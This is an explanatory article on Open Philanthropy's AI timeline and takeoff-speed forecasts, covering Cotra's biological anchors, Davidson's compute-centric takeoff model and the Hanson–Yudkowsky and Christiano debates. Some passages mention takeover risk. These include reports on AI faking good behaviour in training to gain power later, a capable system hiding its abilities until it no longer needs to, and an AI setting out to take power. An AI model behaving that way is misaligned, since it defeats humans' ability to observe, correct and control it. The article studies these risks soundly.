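# Open Philanthropy's AI forecasting reports and the dispute over gradual takeoff

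## What was Open Philanthropy forecasting, and what is the dispute over takeoff?

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation that now goes by another name, was the largest funder of work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Between 2020 and 2023 its staff published long quantitative reports on when AI would match human abilities and how fast the world would change as it approached them. The reports touched on an argument, dating from 2008, about takeoff, which is AI's rise to overwhelming ability. Some participants expect AI to get there through a series of slightly weaker systems, while others expect a jump, with little in the weaker systems to warn of it.

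### The funder and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It published all the forecasting reports under that name, then became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it wanted to serve more donors. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare, and it said its AI safety funding began in 2015. Other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving (2026) reported, but Good Ventures remains the largest source.

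Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2025, more than double the figure for 2024. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of funders, puts its 2025 giving at about $400 million, against $60 million for the next largest, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. Many of the survey's numbers are best guesses, but taken at face value, they put Coefficient Giving's share of the listed funders' giving at nearly three quarters in 2025. That share is expected to fall to a little over half in 2026 because newcomers such as the OpenAI Foundation plan to spend heavily.

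### Why a funder made its own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best known of the reports, explained their purpose on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.) Open Philanthropy split its giving among three "worldviews", each combining moral commitments and factual beliefs. One puts the long-run future first and so favours work to prevent human extinction. The other two focus on those alive now, and differ over whether to count animals. A worldview investigation was research to help decide how much money each worldview should get, and occasionally what strategy to follow within one.

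The arrival date of advanced AI was an obvious thing for Open Philanthropy to forecast. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Cotra's report uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky relied on conversations with technical advisers, and his estimate did a good deal to make AI a priority for senior staff. In 2018 and early 2019, the organisation had to plan for much larger budgets and decide which causes should get the increase, since Tuna and Moskovitz meant to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that timelines seemed the most urgent of the factual questions that could affect how the money was divided, and that the staff wanted to defer less to advisers. She had planned a fairly simple check of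 the advisers' arguments, but it turned into a much longer project.

Open Philanthropy's forecasting work started from a budget decision, and the question was when AI would arrive. The first report devoted to how suddenly it would arrive did not come out until 2023. The table draws on a list of staff writings that Open Philanthropy published in October 2024.

| Report | Author and year | Question | Bears mainly on |
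|---|---|---|---|
| *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* | Joe Carlsmith, 2020 | How much computing power would match a brain's capabilities? | Timeline |
| *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* | Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | When will companies or governments be able to afford to train transformative AI? | Timeline |
| *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* | Tom Davidson, 2021 | What does the history of other technologies suggest about AI's arrival? | Timeline |
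| *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* | Tom Davidson, 2021 | Could AI make growth ten times faster by 2100? | Economic effects |
| *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* | Tom Davidson, 2023 | Once AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, how long until it can automate 100%? | Takeoff speed |
| *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Joe Carlsmith, 2023 (essay version of a longer report) | Would highly intelligent AI seek power over humans? | Danger |
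| *Scheming AIs* | Joe Carlsmith, 2023 | Will AI systems fake good behaviour in training to gain power later? | Danger |

Open Philanthropy added that these writings do not represent an institutional view, and that it has none, because its staff and grantees often disagree. That is a good reason not to treat any one report as policy. But the reports may still lean toward the same view, and an organisation can have a leaning without adopting an official position.

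### Measuring progress in computing power

Cotra's report and Davidson's 2023 report track AI progress through computing power, or "compute", measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Researchers measure the size of a training run, the process that produces an AI model, by its total FLOP. These totals are so large that forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than one of 10²⁴.

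Forecasters use effective compute, which multiplies physical computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define it this way and treat it as what determines an AI's capability. If a laboratory runs ten times as many operations as before, with algorithms that need only a third of the computing power to reach the same performance, its effective compute rises thirtyfold, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

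The measure is much more useful for forecasting if AI improves as inputs accumulate than if the decisive step is a single new idea. In 2008, one side of the takeoff debate expected something close to the latter.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Takeoff is the transition from AI with large economic effects to AI that can do all human cognitive work and more. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on the blog they shared at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute, later published the debate as an e-book. MIRI became the institution most closely associated with the view that takeoff will be sudden.

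Yudkowsky argued that at some point an AI would become good enough at AI design to improve itself in a sustained way. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and its abilities would shoot up towards the limit of what its hardware allows. He called this "FOOM", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, in a passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes from the debate. But in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) he wrote that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. It depended on one system pulling far ahead of everyone else.

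Hanson thought the growth this required was far out of line with experience. In *What Core Argument?* (2008) he put it at over twenty orders of magnitude of capability in roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected that reading. He pictured some years of work to reach the critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and further gains after that. His version is less extreme, but in it a single project still outpaces the world economy.

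Hanson preferred to reason from past growth. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he argued that the world's overall growth rate has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He said that dozens of other new factors had no such effect, and that the gains from the three jumps spread more equally each time. He considered an AI's ability to redesign itself one more new factor, and saw no special reason to expect it to let one machine take over the world.

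Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected an economy with machine minds to grow very quickly. They disagreed about whether that growth would be local, so "fast versus slow" describes their dispute poorly. In a live debate in 2011, Hanson said Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of happening and that somebody should be working on it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson's underlying disagreement was about hardware. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human. Hanson gave more weight to hardware and the slow accumulation of knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson because AI's advances since 2012 have depended on huge increases in computing power. This supports forecasting from compute, but doesn't settle whether the last stretch of progress will resemble the earlier ones.

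### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their designers intend), took up the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He gave slow takeoff a testable definition, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, and in one year if it grows 100%. World output now takes around 25 years to double. Even in the "slow" takeoff Christiano predicted, the world would therefore go through several years of growth far beyond anything in modern experience before reaching something more extreme.

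Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than the finished thing, and that a somewhat worse AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) would have nearly as large an impact. If both premises hold, the worse version comes first and transforms the economy before the better one exists. He thought history strongly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The objection he took most seriously was the comparison with chimpanzees. Their brains differ only modestly from ours, yet they have nothing like a tenth of our technology. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas AI developers will push for usefulness at every stage.

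In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts tested the definition against history by looking for doublings of world output that were not preceded by a doubling over at most four times as many years. It found two, both before 3000 BC, and one of them seems to coincide with the start of farming. The industrial revolution was not an exception. The two exceptions are limited evidence because estimates of output that far back are sparse. But farming is also one of Hanson's three great jumps, and a takeoff would be more like those jumps than like ordinary growth.

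Output may be the wrong measure of takeoff. The slides on the compute-centric framework distinguish how quickly AI's abilities improve from how quickly its effect on the world grows, and Christiano's definition covers only the effect. The two could differ because laws could keep capable AI out of the economy for years. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, and Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

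Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Date, speed and danger

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will exist. Takeoff speed concerns how long the final stage of development lasts, and gradualism is the claim that capabilities rise continuously during that stage. People often conflate the three.

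Someone with a short AI timeline can still expect a gradual takeoff. An engineer might think AI will do a fifth of human cognitive work in 2028, half by 2030 and all of it by 2031, with the progress visible to everyone. Someone with a long timeline can expect a sudden takeoff. A philosopher might think current methods will stall and that AI won't do all human cognitive work until 2070, when a small team will find the missing idea and its system will surpass the rest of the world within a month.

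Neither the engineer nor the philosopher has said whether AI will be dangerous. The engineer may believe that her steadily improving systems will eventually seize control, and the philosopher may trust his to obey. Cotra's 2020 report rests on steadily growing compute, but in a 2022 essay she argued that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead with the most straightforward methods.

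The word "slow" has added to the confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recounts how its author long took the phrase to mean a takeoff that takes more time. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used it that way, for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Christiano's slow takeoff could be over in a few years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

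The questions constrain each other somewhat. Anyone who predicts a date for the most powerful AI and a gradual takeoff has to expect large effects before that date. If those effects don't appear, that is evidence against the two predictions together.

### What a funder has riding on it

Christiano wrote in *Takeoff speeds* that he pictured plans for AGI playing out in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He thought others pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. A foundation would spend its money differently in these two worlds. In the first, it can pay researchers to test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and can expect governments to be paying attention. In the second, researchers have to develop the theory beforehand, without trial and error.

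*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should work more on the capacity to steer governments and companies, and less on getting every technical detail right in advance. It also argues that gradual takeoff has a drawback, because it leaves the outcome to competition among many firms and states, while in a sudden takeoff whoever builds the first such AI controls the process.

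In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky touched on whether such warnings would come. Hanson remarked that if an AI's rise took two years and it became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. He also held that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has the values its makers intended. A later form of the worry is that a capable system might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to, so that smooth progress would look from outside like no progress followed by a leap.

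Gradual progress makes useful warnings possible but doesn't guarantee them. Someone has to be able to observe the weaker systems, and the stronger systems have to resemble them in the ways that matter. A foundation that expects both conditions to hold can save some of its money for the problems that early systems reveal. One that expects a sudden jump has to fund theoretical work now, with few experiments to help it judge which theory is right.

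## How did the biological anchors report arrive at a date?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford the computing power to train transformative AI. Trends in prices and budgets can help answer that question, so she used it instead of trying to predict the AI's arrival directly. She pictured one very large model, trained much as companies trained models in 2020, that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster.

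The report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Cotra released it as a draft and asked readers not to pass its charts around on social media. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The answer is a probability distribution, not a single number.
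2. Lower the estimate each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Project how many FLOP the richest developer could buy each year, from the price of hardware and the willingness to spend.
4. For each year, read off how much of the distribution lies below what that developer can afford.

For example, if a developer could afford 10³¹ FLOP in 2040 and 40% of that year's distribution lay below 10³¹, the model would give a 40% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2040.

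Most of the report is about the first step, which has no trend to extrapolate. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

### The brain's computing power

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it as her reference point. She took her estimate of the brain's computing power from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who used four methods to produce it in a companion report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

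The most direct of these methods counts the signals passing through the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on about 0.1 to 2 signals per second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

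Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, whereas Cotra needed to know how much it would take to train one. In the full text on Open Philanthropy's website, Carlsmith explained that the organisation cared about the hardware needed to run a system because it is related to the hardware needed to train one.

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second, however fast the model runs. She drew on a short study by Christiano, which found that human technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

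This analogy is a weak point. One participant in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought Cotra's approach was better than any alternative, but called the evidence for a steady gap between natural and artificial designs very small and fragile.

### Horizon length

For four of her six anchors, Cotra calculated training cost with a formula:

Training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per example) × (number of examples)

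The number of examples a model needs depends on how many parameters, or adjustable values, it learns. Cotra estimated that this number rises with the parameter count to the power of about 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 74% more examples. If a transformative model resembled existing networks, it would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain.

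The middle term is the horizon length. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends and published a guide to the report in 2022, defines it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word of a text but may take years when it runs a company, and each example then requires many millions of times as much computation.

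Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She gave it 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. Under the formula, training it would take around 60 billion hour-long examples, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. That much compute would have cost about $200 million in 2020, and she thought this explained why nobody had trained such a model.

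Horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The case for a long horizon starts from how slowly models learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. People evolved that ability through feedback that came once per generation, so training a model to have it might require feedback that slow.

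Cotra also listed ways around the problem. People can reward behaviour that they expect to bring benefits later, as adults praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. Some skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's program for the computer game Dota 2 did well in matches of around 20 minutes with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its quick tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

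A model that needs a mixture of short and long examples could have almost any average horizon. Cotra tried a simple rule in which a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. She had no good evidence for either share.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later paper from Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use horizon length in practice to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Horizon length is hard to measure, and developers have ways to save computation, such as starting a model on easier material.

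### The six anchors

Cotra turned these ideas into six hypotheses about how much compute training would require, which she called biological anchors. For each one, the table gives her median estimate with 2020 algorithms, how quickly she expected the requirement to fall, how far it could fall by 2100, and the probability she gave the hypothesis.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP, 2020 | Halving time | Largest reduction | Weight |
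|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's upbringing | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples lasting years | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 30% |
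| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | – | – | 10% |

**Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Cotra raised the figure about a thousandfold, mainly because AI models need far more experience than people do.

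She then ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷. If so little computation were enough, she argued, some company would already have made a fortune from it. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. She also objected that the anchor implied world growth would jump from 3% to 30% a year with nothing in between, while technological progress is usually continuous.

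**Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. This anchor treats each byte as one parameter, on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains rather than through the brains themselves. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. If they could, she estimated, the video game learner would cost only a couple of million dollars, yet nobody had managed to build one.

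**Evolution.** Neurons appeared roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and that each had a nematode worm's nervous system performing 10,000 FLOP per second. The product of these three numbers is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She considered this very likely to be more than enough, because by this estimate AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution.

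Cotra set the weights by starting with the long-horizon anchor, which she considered a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side. She gave an 80% chance that the amount of compute it implied, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI, and a 90% chance that the amount implied by the evolution anchor, or less, would be. She divided the 80% among the hypotheses that required less compute according to how plausible she found each. In the remaining 10% of cases, she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century. She acknowledged that the division depended on intuitions that vary between people.

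### From GPT-3 to the medium-horizon requirement

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. It requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 300 billion times (11.5 orders of magnitude) the roughly 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Cotra put the price of computing in 2020 at about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she called optimistic. At that price, a run the size of GPT-3's costs $1 million. She expected a rapid build-up to a $1 billion run by 2025, when a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. After that she assumed steadier trends:

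- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and levels off after about six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She chose this limit by looking at past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The economy itself grows 3% a year.
- The FLOP requirement halves every two years, until it has fallen a thousandfold.

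If we start from an American GDP of about $21 trillion in 2020 and treat the limits as hard stops, the affordable and required amounts of computation meet in about 2044.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2044 | Change, 2020–2044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 780-fold rise |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 million | $1 billion | $430 billion | 430,000-fold rise |
| Affordable FLOP | 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³¹ | 300-million-fold rise |
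| Required FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ | 5 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³¹ | 1,000-fold fall |

Spending contributes the most, about 5.6 of the 11.5 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 from algorithms and 2.9 from hardware. More than half of spending's contribution comes in the first five years. Spending reaches its limit in about 2042 and can then grow only as fast as the economy. If algorithms did not improve, the two lines would not meet until about 2066.

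The same arithmetic puts the lifetime anchor's median within reach in about 2028, the short-horizon anchor's in 2036, the long-horizon anchor's in 2063 and the evolution anchor's in 2078. The smallest and largest anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude in compute, but their dates are only 50 years apart. While all three trends continue, they close the gap by more than 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold error about the brain moves the date by less than two and a half years. Once spending and algorithms have reached their limits, the same error moves it by more than seven years.

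The strangeness of the anchors matters less than it first seems. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that the forecast barely changes if every anchor is dropped except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days.

### The result and its caveats

When Cotra combined the anchors, she got a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The model can't reach 90% this century because she set aside 10% for the possibility that the requirements exceed all the anchors.

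These are dates when a training run becomes affordable, and AI could arrive earlier or later. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of AI arriving very early, since regulation or some other unforeseen bottleneck could hold developers back. Her estimates of training cost also assume that developers have the necessary data and training environments. She thought the model understated the chance of AI arriving by later dates, because researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020 by then.

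Karnofsky wrote a summary for lay readers, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which called the report the forecast he found most informative. He later agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of it, but defended its usefulness in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Treating the forecast as a bound has some merit. Training one giant model is a brute-force way to build transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a loose upper limit. But a reader who sees "50% by 2052" will probably take it as a best guess, and Cotra did use 2050 as her median.

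Her most important caveat was that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, and had spent less time on it than on the other three parts of the model (the 2020 requirement, computing prices and spending). Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on programs that classify images. They retrained six leading programs dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the performance of the first. The last needed 44 times less computation than the first, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

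Cotra chose slower rates, of 2 to 3.5 years, partly because image classification is a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers were trying to improve directly. Nobody could do the same for transformative AI, which had not been built. She also thought that progress might require separate advances in areas such as vision, language and movement. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

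Using the 16-month rate in the medium-horizon calculation does not change the date by itself. Algorithmic progress reaches its thousandfold limit in 2033 instead of 2040, but the lines still meet in 2044. Removing the limit as well moves the date to about 2039. The limits therefore matter as much as the rate, and there is even less evidence for them. Later measurements found much faster algorithmic progress than Cotra assumed, which is the main reason her forecast was too late, according to the retrospective.

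### Nostalgebraist's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the anchors as a guide to AI. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected to the report's structure. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Nostalgebraist argued that the report was mostly an elaboration of the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips, will continue. On this view, if computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution, so the pages on worms and genomes add little. Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

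The retrospective replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first. Assuming continued progress in hardware doesn't settle whether the date is 2030 or 2090, so the report's calculation is still useful.

The medium-horizon example partly supports both positions. Hardware provides only a quarter of the increase, so the report does more than extrapolate Moore's law. But if chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2025, spending and algorithms would both reach their limits, and the largest affordable training run in 2100 would still be about 30 times too small. The short-horizon median would be only about five years later, around 2041. The report's high probability for the whole century therefore depends heavily on hardware, while its probability for the next two decades depends more on spending and algorithms.

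Nostalgebraist's passing remark is therefore the more damaging one. Cotra spent most of her effort on the 2020 requirement, where a tenfold error might shift the date by a few years, and little on the trends, where errors compound every year. She published her spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own numbers, but she gave each trend a single value instead of a range. The final probabilities are too confident because they reflect her doubts about the anchors but almost none of her doubts about the trends.

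### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forward by ten years, to about 2040. She had adopted a less demanding threshold for transformative AI. She reasoned that a system that could automate AI research would soon lead to everything else, and that much of that research is programming, where feedback comes quickly. She had also become less sure that a model needs long training episodes to learn new skills efficiently, which made the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

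Another reason was that larger models had kept improving, without any major failure that would cast doubt on scaling. She also now allowed for AI's early successes to attract more investment and speed up research, whereas the original model had treated spending and algorithmic progress as trends that AI did not affect. Davidson built his 2023 takeoff model around this feedback loop.

### Forecasts by other methods

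Open Philanthropy's staff also tried approaches that did not involve brains or training runs. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a mathematical model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. Over that span, growth tended to speed up as the economy got larger. When Roodman extended the pattern, output became infinite at a median date of 2047. Since nothing physical grows without limit, he read this as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable and that the steady growth of the past century may not last.

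Roodman's median is close to Cotra's, but it isn't independent evidence for her date. His model contains no AI, and growth has failed to accelerate for decades. In a 2021 report on explosive growth, Davidson asked whether AI could restart the acceleration. The richest economies have grown about 2% a year since 1900. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson found it plausible that the rate could be ten times higher by 2100 if AI can replace human workers in most jobs. His report is mainly about the effects of advanced AI and does little to establish when it will arrive.

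Davidson's other report of that year, on "semi-informative priors", did address the date. He imagined someone who knows when AI research began, how much effort has gone into it and how often comparable projects have succeeded, but not how close today's systems are to human ability. Each year of failure lowers the estimated chance of success in the next, while rapid growth in the number of researchers and in computing power raises it. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

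The 2036 figure is close to the 10% that Karnofsky gave in 2016, but the figure for 2100 is only about a quarter of Cotra's. Most of the difference comes from Davidson's choice to imagine a forecaster who doesn't know about GPT-3 and has no opinion on how much computing power a mind requires.

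## How did the 2023 takeoff model work?

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) modeled how long takeoff would last if AI takes over part of the research that improves it. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. The median across his simulations was about three years.

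### What counts as 20%

In the first part of the full report, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson defined a cognitive task as any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and some of a plumber's work, such as looking at a leak and choosing how to fix it. He weighted each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020.

In the model, AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary engineering and reorganisation would be profitable and would take less than a year for an organisation that prioritised it. To automate the task, developers also need enough computing power to replace everyone who does it with copies of the AI.

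The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could bring AI to 5% of tasks, while at 50% it might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI that automated 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson thought that by the time AI reached 100%, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

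These milestones describe what AI could do, and actual use may lag far behind. In a post about the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that if AI does what people intend, its use would take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because workers would resist and people would hesitate to hand over decisions. But an AI that set out to take power could have most of its impact in one sudden step.

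### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson estimated the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess was 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from one to eight plausible. He assumed that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which lies between the medians of Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. Training AI that can perform 20% of tasks would then take 10³² FLOP.

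His evidence for the gap is weak, as he acknowledged, and it points in several directions.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing AI | A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would not reach 20%, and AGI needs 10³⁶ | Under 9 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | It might take two more improvements as large as this one | About 5 |
| Brain size and IQ | A brain ten times larger might span the whole range | About 2 |
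| Partial automation | Automating part of a job may be almost as hard as automating all of it | Smaller |
| Horizon length | The easiest 20% may need only short examples, and the rest long ones | Over 5 |

The training run for OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 300 times larger than the one for its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson compared what the two models could do and guessed that going from 20% to 100% of tasks might take two more increases of that size. Together, those would make the training run 90,000 times larger, or about five orders of magnitude.

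The brain comparison starts from a correlation in which people with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 24 successive 10% increases, so the trend would add about 120 points, an extrapolation Davidson called heroic. A neural network with ten times as many parameters also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes about 100 times as much computation, a gap of two orders of magnitude. When he instead used the computation a brain performs over a lifetime of learning, the gap was only one order of magnitude.

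Horizon length, the idea from Cotra's report, suggests a much larger gap. An AI trained on examples lasting ten seconds might handle a fifth of the economy's tasks, while the rest might require examples lasting a month. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so this difference alone is more than five orders of magnitude.

The difficulty of partial automation lowers the estimate. The tasks in a job depend on each other, and firms set up their offices for one person who knows the whole context. Firms normally take decades to reorganise work around a new technology. If takeoff lasts only a few years, they won't have time, and AI that can take over part of a job may need to be nearly as capable as AI that can do all of it.

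### Growth from human investment

The speed is how quickly effective compute grows in the largest training run:

Effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means the efficiency of the training algorithms. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson split spending into the amount the world spends on AI chips and the share of those chips used for the largest training run.

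He expected investment to accelerate once investors and governments "wake up" to the value of AI. He assumed this would happen when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. The table gives his estimates for the period after that, excluding any contribution from AI.

| Component | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chips used in the largest run | About 1 year, until it reaches a limit | 0.3 |
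| World spending on chips | About 3 years | 0.1 |
| FLOP per dollar | About 3 years at first, then shorter | 0.1 at first |
| Software | About 2.2 years | 0.14 |

(Davidson also described the share of chips as tripling each year, but the 72% continuous growth rate he gave for it works out to a doubling, and a doubling fits his totals.)

Davidson modeled hardware and software progress with a standard type of economic growth model, which relates progress to cumulative research spending. In the historical data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research came with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending had been growing at 5% a year, so FLOP per dollar grew at about 25%. If annual spending starts growing at 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth, so hardware progress starts at its old pace and then accelerates.

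Software doubles only about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative spending. Davidson expected that spending to grow at 25% a year, so he put software growth at 31% a year. He followed Cotra in assuming that algorithms for AGI had been improving more slowly than most measurements suggested, doubling every 2.5 years instead of every one or two. A less cautious assumption would bring AGI two to five years closer and shorten takeoff.

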